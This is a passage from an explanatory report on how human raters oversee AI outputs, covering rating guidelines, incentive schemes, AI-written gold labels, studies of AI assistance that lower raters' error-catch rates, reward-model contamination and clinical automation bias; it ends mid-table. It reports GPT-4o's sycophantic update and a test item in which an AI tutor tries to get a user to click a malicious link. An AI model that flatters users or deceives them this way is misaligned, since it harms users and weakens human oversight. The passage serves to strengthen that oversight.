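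The experiment had no independent answer for each post, so it can't show which group labelled the posts more accurately. Röttger and colleagues conclude that guidelines can get people to apply a specified belief in place of their own. That is the right result for a company enforcing a content policy, because users should get the same decision whoever handles their case, and a written rule lets outsiders see the standard and object to it. Under this approach, a disagreement between raters means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

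When researchers want to know what people believe, disagreement between raters may reflect real differences in belief or mistakes, and Röttger and colleagues warn that agreement statistics can't show which. Descriptive surveys of this kind also need many raters. They cite one that collected judgments from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples.

Factual questions usually need a single standard too. A rater's personal taste shouldn't affect her judgment of whether a summary adds something that isn't in the article. But a check for unforeseen faults needs raters who can report problems that no rule covers. Unlike an answer in an opinion survey, a reported fault may be real or imaginary, so the laboratory has to invite open reports and then investigate them.

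In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the standard tests had looked good and most users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, began withdrawing it within days, and later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it, so the scores missed a problem that the testers had noticed but not precisely named.

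OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good. A laboratory could apply the same idea to ordinary rating by asking raters "Is anything wrong with this answer?" before showing them the checklist. Raters could then notice unlisted faults before the rules directed their attention elsewhere.

### Paying raters for matching answers

A laboratory with no answer key may pay raters for agreeing with one another, which economists call output agreement. This rewards a rater for predicting what others will say, even when she believes something else.

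Suppose a rater is comparing two summaries of a news story. She has looked for one of summary B's quotations in the story and can't find it, so she is 80 per cent sure that summary A is better. But B reads more smoothly, and she expects 70 per cent of other raters to choose it without checking. Her expected pay is

| Payment scheme | If she reports A | If she reports B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for the right answer | $0.80 | $0.20 |
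| $1 for matching one other rater | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| $1 for matching the majority of nine others | $0.10 | $0.90 |

The last row assumes that the other nine choose independently. Comparing her with a majority penalises her dissent even more, because if each of the others has a 70 per cent chance of choosing B, there is a 90 per cent chance that most of them will choose it.

Mixing the schemes can restore the incentive to be honest. If a share x of her pay depends on being right and the rest on matching one other rater, reporting A pays better when

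0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) > 0.2x + 0.7(1 − x)

which is true when x is above 40 per cent. A rater who was less sure of her finding, or who expected more people to disagree, would need a larger share.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, proved that when people care only about the reward, paying them for matching answers always supports a stable outcome in which they answer from common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. They may then not reveal what they know privately. In one of the paper's examples, two players earn points for typing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", since the other player may not know the species.

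Their most striking example has two raters who both know the right answer and both report the wrong one. Call the answers A and B, and suppose there are three possible situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Right answer | A | B | B |
| What the first rater can tell | It is 1 | It is 2 or 3 | It is 2 or 3 |
| What the second rater can tell | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 or 2 | It is 3 |

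If the second rater is honest, she reports A in situations 1 and 2, because A is then slightly more likely to be right, and B in situation 3. When the first rater sees that the situation is 2 or 3, she is certain that B is right. But there is a 58 per cent chance that the situation is 2, in which case the second rater will say A, so the first rater should say A to match her. The first rater will then say A every time, and the second rater does best to do the same. As a result, neither rater ever reports B, although it is right 60 per cent of the time and both are certain it is right in situation 3.

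Waggoner and Chen also proved that no payment scheme can guarantee to draw out more than common knowledge unless it checks answers against the truth or assumes something about what participants know. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives one such assumption for a choice between two answers. Honest reporting is stable if a rater who thinks A is better also thinks the other rater probably agrees, and likewise for B. This assumption is reasonable for obvious faults, such as swearing in a children's story. It fails when a rater knows she has spotted something others will miss, and those are the reports a safety check needs most.

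*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes output agreement, which pays raters when their answers match, as a disguised game of guessing the majority opinion. It notes that people who wrongly assume most others share their view will still report honestly. Some real raters will also be honest because they care about the work. But a laboratory can create the same incentive without paying for matches, by dropping raters whose agreement is low. A rater who wants to keep the job then has a reason to predict the majority.

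### When an AI supplies the gold answers

Gold questions are items with known answers that a laboratory mixes into raters' ordinary work. A rater who gets too many wrong may need retraining or lose the job. When experts work out the answers independently, gold questions reward raters for being right. But expert answers are expensive, and a laboratory may be tempted to have an AI write them, or to discard any expert answer that the AI disputes.

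In the following invented example, two raters answer 100 yes-or-no gold questions. The AI is right on 90 of them.

| | Rater who catches the AI's errors | Rater who repeats them |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 90 the AI got right | 80 | 90 |
| Right, of the 10 the AI got wrong | 10 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score against the AI's answers | 80% | 100% |
| Score after dropping questions on which the AI and the expert disagree | 89% | 100% |

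The raters are equally accurate, but if the AI writes the gold answers, an 85 per cent cut-off removes the rater who catches the AI's errors, because each catch counts as a mistake. Screening is less harmful because it doesn't penalise catches, but it removes every question on which a rater could show that she sees more than the AI, so a test built this way can't measure q0.

An AI's standard can also differ greatly from the one people have used. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had language models label online news comments that already had gold labels. One model, Haiku, labelled 22.3 per cent of about 1.25 million comments toxic, and its kappa with the gold labels was 0.25. The published error rates imply that only about 8 per cent of the comments are toxic by the gold labels, and that the two sets of labels agree on about 80 per cent. Suppose a company used Haiku's labels to test a moderator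 whose judgements all matched the gold labels. She would be marked wrong on nearly four-fifths of the comments that Haiku labelled toxic. On a test where Haiku had labelled half the comments toxic, she would score about 59 per cent. Either set of labels may be wrong, but replacing the gold labels with Haiku's would change what the company's moderators learn to call toxic.

AI already helps write standards for judging other AI systems. To test whether its models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI had models such as GPT-5 help write prompts and rubrics (short notes on what a compliant answer must do). At least one researcher reviewed each prompt by hand. Such review can catch bad drafts, but a reviewer who reads the AI's draft first is not making a blind judgment. Gold questions are safer if an expert writes the answer before seeing the AI's. If the two answers disagree, a second expert can judge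 the question blind. The question is especially worth keeping if she confirms the first expert's answer.

### Consensus meetings and pressure to agree

When three raters split two to one, the laboratory may ask them to discuss the case until they agree. Discussion can improve the label if, for example, the dissenter has found an invented quotation and persuades the others by pointing it out. But she may also give in because she is outnumbered or wants to finish. Either way, the final record shows three matching labels, and kappa calculated after the meeting doesn't show how the raters reached them.

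In the English breast screening data described earlier, second readers were somewhat more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had done so. Those readers saw only the first reader's decision on a screen. Raters in a meeting also hear reasons, which might make them more accurate, but they might also defer to a supervisor if one is in the room.

A laboratory can find out which effect is stronger in its own meetings by comparing the labels from before the discussion with an independent expert's judgment on a sample of the disputed cases. If the dissenters were right in 40 of 100 sampled cases but persuaded the others in only 5, the meetings are mostly enforcing the majority view.

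Working conditions may add to the pressure. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. One of them, Levario, spent a year classed as temporary, without paid time off or holiday pay. Workers hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages, and hundreds of workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. In interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist in India said she earned more for each extra task and competed with others for assignments. Another, who trained xAI's chatbot, lost the job after six months because the company didn't renew her contract.

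These accounts show why a rater might avoid being an outlier or spending twenty minutes defending a label, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a label for those reasons. Working conditions also vary. The 19 InstructGPT raters who responded to a survey generally enjoyed the task, thought the pay fair and appreciated how the researchers communicated with them. To reduce the risk that raters change labels to fit in or save time, a laboratory can pay for time spent on disputed cases and keep raters' agreement rates out of decisions about whom to rehire.

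Before dropping an outlier, the team can check whether she is careless or applies a different standard. If she rates the same items again some weeks later, a careless rater will often contradict herself, while one with a different standard will mostly repeat her earlier labels. An expert can then judge a sample of the items where she disagreed with the other raters, without knowing which label was hers.

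### Keeping dissent, and what it costs

The easiest safeguard is to save each rater's label before any discussion and store the agreed label separately. The laboratory can then recalculate kappa, measure q0 for each rater and revisit old dissenting labels when someone finds a new fault.

Minority labels can also go into training. If 7 of 10 raters prefer answer A, a single majority label records only that A won, so the reward model isn't trained to treat the case as close. With all 10 labels, the standard formula fits best when A scores about 0.85 higher than B (ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85), which gives a predicted 70 per cent preference for A. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which a model that learned each person's labels separately predicted even the combined label better than standard methods did.

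However, this preserves only how much the raters disagreed. A still scores higher than B, so a language model trained on those scores will learn to write answers like A. If the three dissenters chose B because A contained an invented quotation, the reward model can't distinguish their objection from a difference in taste, so somebody has to find out why they disagreed.

A free-text field lets raters explain their ratings. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. The researchers released one dataset with all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, and a shorter one with up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict.

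In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full set of criteria included one calling for a clear moral objection and another calling for a neutral tone without scolding. The short set includes neither, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. Yet the two sets predicted almost equally well how a crowd would rank new answers, matching 75 and 76 per cent of the pairwise orderings. A laboratory that judged the sets by this measure alone would see no reason to keep the longer one.

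The full set still gives extra weight to criteria that more people rated, because its scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so each has only one rating and counts half as much as a ready-made criterion with the same average from 16 people. This weighting may be sensible for measuring public preferences, but a report of a dangerous fault shouldn't lose weight because only one person noticed it.

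*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having raters record which guideline they applied to each item, since most projects lose this information. Together with a free-text field, this record would help researchers find gaps in the rules. If raters often flag an answer but can't name a guideline it breaks, the researchers may have found a fault they had not foreseen.

The CoVal participants' responses were noisy. Some wrote only "Yes" or "+1", and others asked for contradictory things, such as being neutral and taking a side. The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, which can bring the AI's view back into the human check, because a model may discard an unusual objection as irrelevant. People should at least read a random sample of what the models remove.

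Acting on every dissent takes even more work. In the earlier example, a rater using her own judgment caught 60 of the 100 faulty answers. Suppose three such raters work independently and each also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 good answers.

| When an answer goes to an expert | Faulty answers sent, of 100 | Good answers sent, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two raters flag it | 65 | 7 |
| Any rater flags it | 94 | 128 |

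Reviewing every flag finds 29 more faults but requires 150 more reviews, or about five for each extra fault. This may be worthwhile for dangerous medical advice but not for clumsy wording. If the same three raters followed the detailed rules, between them they would flag about 11 of the 40 faults that the rules omit, compared with 37 when they used their own judgment, so keeping every dissent can't make up for instructions that stop people from noticing a problem.

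Noise also makes training labels more expensive. If looser instructions reduce a rater's accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent, a laboratory needs a majority vote of five independent raters to get back to about 90. It can limit this cost by using strict rules for most labels and giving a smaller random sample to raters who work from an open question.

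## Decide what AI help to give human raters

Better instructions do little for a rater who can't judge the answer. A model may write a thousand lines of code or a plan with forty steps, and a contractor with ten minutes can't check all of it. Judging some answers also takes expertise that few raters have. Labs therefore give raters AI help, hoping the raters will catch errors they would otherwise miss. The forms of help differ in how much of the judging they leave to the rater.

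| Form of help | What the AI supplies | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Faults it has found in the answer | Decide whether each fault is real, and look for others |
| Evidence | Search results and quotations | Decide what they show |
| Proposed label | Its own verdict | Accept it or change it |
| Candidate answers | Two or three possible answers, usually with reasons | Choose one or give another |
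| Pre-filled subtasks | Smaller questions, many already answered | Correct the answers and fill the gaps |

### Candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of such help on safety tasks, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The study tested two forms of help.

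Raters given candidate answers saw up to three from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to make raters less inclined to follow its first choice. For subtasks, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions, filled in those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
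|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 65.3% | about 63% |
| Human accuracy, without and with help | 62.5%, then 61.7% | 62.5%, then 64.5% |
| Catch rate, without and with help | 36.7%, then 20.6% | 36.2%, then 21.8% |
| Gain where the model was right (q1) | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Right answers gained, per 1,000 items | 48 | 73 |
| Catches lost, per 1,000 items | 56 | 53 |

The last two rows apply the accuracy identity and show why the totals moved in opposite directions. Both forms of help reduced catches by about the same number, but raters with subtasks gained more right answers where the model was right. Candidate answers would have left accuracy unchanged with a model that was right on 69 per cent of items, and Sonnet was right slightly less often than that. For subtasks, the threshold was only 56 per cent. A laboratory that looked only at accuracy would keep the subtasks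 and drop the candidate answers, though both cut the catch rate by about two-fifths. If q0 and q1 changed by the same amounts as they did here, but with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, even the candidate answers would raise accuracy by five points.

When raters catch fewer of the AI's errors, a laboratory can also do less with the labels later. Always picking the right answer when either the unassisted raters or Sonnet had it would give an accuracy of 78.0 per cent. When raters see candidate answers, that maximum falls to about 72 per cent. For Gemini and subtasks, it falls from 76.6 to about 71 per cent, even though the raters themselves became more accurate.

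Replacing the raters with a second model would not restore the lost independence. The correlation between errors (phi) was 0.41 for people and a model, but 0.60 for the two models. Unassisted people were less accurate overall than either model, yet on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

Shi and colleagues do not present these differences as proven effects of the help. They ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, a recruitment site, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Each form of help also came from a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the display from that of the model. Some groups were also small. The most worrying result for safety concerns detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot, because each error approves one. Accuracy on these plans was 89.7 per cent without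 help, 81.2 with candidate answers and 84.9 with subtasks, but only 11 people did the robot tasks without help.

The researchers also found two mistakes in their own data that an auditor could easily repeat. On one dataset, the unassisted condition included old ratings by mistake, which gave it about seven raters per item instead of three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the AI help appeared to reduce accuracy. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted ratings because people had typed answers in an unexpected format, which the assisted screens didn't allow. Before comparing conditions, an auditor should check that each has the same number of usable ratings per item.

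### How raters lost their catches

Offering alternatives rarely helped raters notice when the model's first choice was wrong, though that was its purpose. When the first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on the deception task, and 16 per cent on a task about which of two replies a user preferred. Shuffling the answers and hiding the model's confidence did not make the right answer stand out, perhaps because the rationales for the wrong one were more persuasive.

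In one deception item, a chatbot made a statement about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters noticed the contradiction. The three assisted raters saw candidate answers, including one that called the chatbot truthful and one that pointed out the contradiction. Two of them chose the answer that called the chatbot truthful.

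Subtasks could mislead raters while appearing to make them think harder. In one case, three unassisted raters took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose the reply that a user worried about streaming had preferred. Three raters with subtasks first saw questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, already answered in favour of the other reply. All three chose that reply, after 57 to 347 seconds. A manager who treated time spent as a sign of careful checking would have had more confidence in the wrong choice. On the cultural knowledge questions, the model had pre-filled 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

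The AI help also led raters to wrong answers that they had not copied from it. One item asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the subtask screen showed only intermediate facts. The three raters each started from a different fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

The help did much more good on questions about bias and fairness, which the researchers built from legislation and medical sources. Both forms of help raised accuracy on these by more than 30 points. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions that called for a web search. The assistant had no search engine for these questions, so raters who trusted it were relying on a weaker source than they could have found themselves.

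Routing can worsen the trade-off in giving raters AI help. Shi and colleagues combined individual raters' answers with the model's by choosing whichever had the higher calibrated confidence. This rule took the model's answer on 60 to 70 per cent of items, which removed most of the benefit of help where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, the system whose raters got candidate answers was still 7.2 points less accurate than the one with unassisted raters. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance. A laboratory that plans to route confident cases to the model should therefore test the help it gives raters with routing switched on.

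### Evidence without a verdict

A rater can use an AI's research without seeing its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot were accurate. The AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

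The assistant alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right on 60.5 per cent, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3 per cent. Sending just those sentences to people raised the whole system's accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then compared ten conditions, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the assistant's output. Each had its own group of about 72 raters. Three of the ten show the trade-off most clearly. (The 45 per cent comes from the other published figures.)

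| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped them most where the AI was right and hurt them most where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence figure also caused over-reliance, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. A bare verdict had no clear effect on the catch rate. Evidence alone was the only form of help that benefited raters where the AI was right without doing detectable harm where it was wrong. One likely reason is that a search can find the right page even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters still depended on the AI's choice of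 pages and couldn't weigh a source it had missed.

The finding of over-reliance is solid, but the case for showing raters evidence is weaker. Evidence was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Even if no form of help worked, nine comparisons would have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one result that strong.

The best display also depends on which cases people see. On these difficult sentences, evidence alone beat the full display by 3.5 points. But if a laboratory tested both on its whole workload, where the assistant is right 87.7 per cent of the time, and q0 and q1 changed by the same amounts as they did here, the full display would raise accuracy by about 11 points and evidence alone by about 7. The laboratory would then choose the full display, which lowers the catch rate most, and might use it on the hard cases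 as well.

### When raters get better at the task

Jain and colleagues next collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote on each sentence. With these votes combined with the AI's confident verdicts, the whole system was 91.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.3 per cent using unassisted votes. Both combined systems beat the AI alone, which demonstrates complementarity. But the researchers opened the later experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the result. They also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to overstate the system's accuracy slightly.

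A later wave of experiments suggests that practice accounted for much of the gain. Individual raters working without help had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set. Combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave almost the same accuracy whether raters had no help (90.3 per cent) or saw evidence (90.5 per cent). On the 280 hard sentences, the display with the most information, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. The AI was still right on only 60.5 per cent of those sentences, so skilled raters could lose more accuracy by following it.

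A laboratory that tests a display on new raters may therefore keep using it long after it starts doing harm. The laboratory could instead leave a random share of each rater's work unassisted and compare it with the assisted work every few months, looking separately at the sentences the AI got wrong.

In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent on the sentences the AI got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on it too much with or without the bonus. Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of help.

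### Help on the cases where the AI is unsure

Candidate answers may do less harm if raters see them only when the model is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long stories, factual searches and deception. They took the items on which the model was least confident and showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

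On the 122 test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. About two-thirds of the gain came from items the model got right, where human accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. On the items the model got wrong, human accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, because raters adopted a suggestion in 61 per cent of the judgments where the model was wrong. That figure doesn't establish over-reliance by the narrower definition used here, because raters would have been wrong on most of those items anyway and their catch rate did not fall. The result is still disappointing for a safety check, since most of the improvement came from raters accepting answers the model could have supplied by itself.

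Two differences may explain why the catch rate held up here but fell in the study by Shi and colleagues. Raters here started with a catch rate of only 19 per cent, so they had fewer catches to lose. This test also used only low-confidence items, whereas Shi and colleagues included items on which the model was confidently wrong. When a model's confidence is split between two answers, its second choice is more likely to be right. A test restricted to such items can't show whether raters catch confident errors. On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was useless for identifying errors.

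Xu and colleagues also tried splitting tasks into subtasks, and the results depended on whether a task could be divided cleanly. Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent on factual searches, where each step was a separate lookup, but fell to zero on the deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks about matters such as weeds and groundcover. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so raters could answer all ten correctly without considering that question.

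The deception items numbered fewer than 30 and were all chosen because the model found them hard, but the cause is clear enough to act on. Shi and colleagues later had the model state the overall aim first and explain how each subtask served it. Accuracy on one of the same deception datasets was then about 72 per cent with subtasks, compared with 61 per cent without. They used a different model and more of the items, so the new instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

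The "unassisted" raters in these studies may have had some AI help too. Xu and colleagues let participants consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Shi and colleagues forbade outside help in the robot tasks, but the other instructions they checked did not say whether raters could search the web. If raters in the comparison group ask a chatbot, their errors may already resemble the model's, in which case the study will underestimate how much the AI help it provides reduces the catch rate. An auditor who wants blind judgments has to make sure that raters use neither the laboratory's AI nor their own.

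### Critiques and debates

Critique models were an earlier attempt to help people judge work they could not easily check. CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, wrote comments on bugs in code produced by other models. A critique gives the rater something specific to check. If the comment is that line 40 divides by zero, she can look at line 40. According to the summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between finding more faults and inventing more. A laboratory that tunes a critic to miss fewer faults will therefore give raters more invented ones to reject.

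The rater can check the faults listed in a critique, but the critique doesn't help her find faults the critic missed. If she takes a short list of comments as a sign that the rest is sound, she will miss the same faults. To measure this, a laboratory can record q0 separately for faults the critic mentioned and faults it missed.

Debate is meant to fill the gap by having AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the research that Jain and colleagues review, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge had not read. Extra rounds of argument added nothing. One of the ten conditions in their own experiment was a simple debate, in which one AI report argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. Raters were right on 64.9 per cent of the hard sentences,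 compared with 67.3 per cent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit from it where it was right. They may have ignored the two long reports. The researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides, so the experiment is a weak test of what debate could do.

Later work has partly shifted from giving raters better arguments to giving them material they can judge for themselves, as the evidence-only display does. Shi and colleagues suggest that more capable models may have to supply evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify, so that raters can assess answers they could not have produced.

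### Suggested labels and inflated scores

The simplest help is to fill in a label and ask the rater to confirm it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this changes people's answers. In the study, 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people judged each of 200 quotations, choosing from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" (a reason to get vaccinated). Some annotators worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

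When annotators worked without suggestions, a majority of them chose the same label as GPT-4 in 40 per cent of cases. With suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the labels came from an AI made little difference. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8 per cent of its labels when they worked alone, and on 38 per cent when its labels were already highlighted on the form. A laboratory that judged quality by agreement would have interpreted these increases as a large improvement in quality.

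The suggestions also changed what the quotations appeared to show. Unassisted annotators judged that speakers based their vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 quotations, while annotators who saw GPT-4's labels judged that they did so in 19. A health department reading the AI-assisted results would get quite a different picture of why people choose vaccination.

GPT-4 appeared to improve as well. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted labels, although its answers were the same. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but were no faster.

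Schroeder and colleagues showed that when people review an AI's labels, their final labels are much closer to the AI's than when they judge without them. The study doesn't show that GPT-4 led people into error, because these tasks have no independent right answer, and GPT-4's labels may sometimes have been better than the crowd's. The annotators were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and experts might have been influenced less.

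*Showing AI suggestions later* keeps most of their value. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what speakers reveal about themselves in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgment. An expert then reviewed disagreements. The model sometimes found examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Because the project kept the first labels, the researchers could see what the model had added.

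### How an assistant's errors could reach the reward model

In RLHF, the reward model has no way to tell whether a rater formed a preference herself or took it from her assistant. It treats both as human judgments. Suppose raters compare a correct answer, A, with an answer, B, that contains an error the assistant has missed. As in the 1,000-case example, 40 per cent of blind raters make the same mistake as the AI and prefer B, but 75 per cent do so when they can see its verdict. With enough labels, the standard formula gives B this score relative to A:

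blind raters: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41  
assisted raters: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = +1.10

A language model trained on the blind labels learns to avoid answers like B, while one trained on the assisted labels learns to produce them. Hiring more raters would only make the wrong preference look more certain. The usual test of a reward model checks whether it predicts labels held out from training, so it would not reveal the problem if raters produced those labels with the same assistant.

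Like raters' own mistakes, an assistant's errors are dangerous when they form a pattern, such as when it regularly overlooks flaws in answers that cite a source. The risk should be greatest when the assistant belongs to the same family as the model in training, because it is then more likely to miss that model's errors.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain. Jain and colleagues showed in experiments that some displays lead raters to repeat an assistant's errors, and Schroeder and colleagues showed that suggestions shift whole sets of labels towards the model's. On the next step, training a model on the labels, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites 2020 work by Díaz in which annotators' biases carried over into the trained models' predictions. Díaz's work concerned people's own biases in subjective tasks, not errors they had taken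 from an assistant.

None of these studies compared a reward model trained on assisted labels with one trained on blind labels. Shi and colleagues say only that if help makes people reproduce a model's errors, feedback that people have reviewed may still reward unsafe behaviour. This inference is strong, because a reward model is trained to fit whatever labels it receives. Nobody has measured how large the effect is, or how often it outweighs the benefit of more accurate labels on other answers.

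A laboratory could measure it directly:

1. Collect blind and assisted labels for the same pairs of answers, using different raters of similar skill.
2. Train one reward model on each set, and a third on the assistant's own labels.
3. Have experts judge a separate set of pairs blind, and pick out those on which the assistant is wrong.
4. Compare how often each reward model prefers the assistant's wrong choice.

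If the second reward model repeats the assistant's errors almost as often as the third, the raters are adding little on those pairs, however accurate they are overall. The laboratory would then have reason to hide the assistant's verdict or show it only after the rater's first answer. It should also store with each label exactly what help the rater saw, so that it can later find the labels an unreliable assistant influenced and retrain without them.

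## Validate decision support in the clinic

Clinicians often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, for example from a biopsy or from two years without cancer appearing. Before a diagnostic tool goes into use, a hospital or manufacturer can therefore measure how often clinicians catch its errors. The usual validation study collects much of the data needed, but its main result is an average over all cases, which is a poor measure of the catch rate.

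### What the usual reader study measures

In a reader study, several clinicians judge the same archived cases with and without the AI. A washout period between the two readings, typically four to six weeks, lets the clinicians forget the cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a typical example, published by the radiological society RSNA, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was similar without the AI (81.7 per cent) and with it (87.2 per cent), and so was reading time.

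An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve starts from suspicion scores. The reader gives each film a score, say from 0 to 100. Any cut-off turns the scores into yes-or-no decisions, with a certain sensitivity and a certain false alarm rate. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off, and the area under it (AUC) sums up the curve in one number:

AUC = P(a random cancer scores higher than a random healthy film)

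Ties count as half. A reader who guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one who ranks every cancer above every healthy film has an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how cautious the reader is or how many films show cancer, so it is useful for comparing readers.

But the AUC is an average over all the cancers. If the AI misses a share m of them, then

AUC = (1 − m) × AUC for cancers the AI finds + m × AUC for cancers it misses

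In this invented example, the AI finds 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10.

| | Reader without AI | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the 90 cancers the AI finds | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| AUC for the 10 cancers the AI misses | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AUC for all cancers | 0.854 | 0.897 |

The researchers would report that the AI improved the reader's performance, even though she now does little better than guessing on the cancers the AI missed. The total would not show a loss until the middle row fell to 0.17, when she would be ranking those cancers below most healthy films. Few studies of ordinary size could detect the problem even if someone looked for it. If the set contains 75 cancers and the AI misses one in ten, there are only seven or eight misses to examine.

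Total accuracy can hide a loss in the same way. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it. Correct decisions rose from 562 to 610, but the number of cancers found fell from 307 to 284. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed. They also raised far fewer false alarms. A screening programme might accept that trade, but the total number of correct decisions doesn't reveal it.

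The radiologists mostly gave way where they were unsure. On films that they had placed in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion, the two reading positions switched from positive to negative 30 and 48 per cent of the time. On the films they had rated most suspicious, they almost never did. The lost cancers were mainly small ones. (Two of the three radiologists were also authors of the study.)

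### Experiments that isolate wrong advice

To measure the catch rate, researchers need many cases on which the AI is wrong. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten AI ratings were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

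| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
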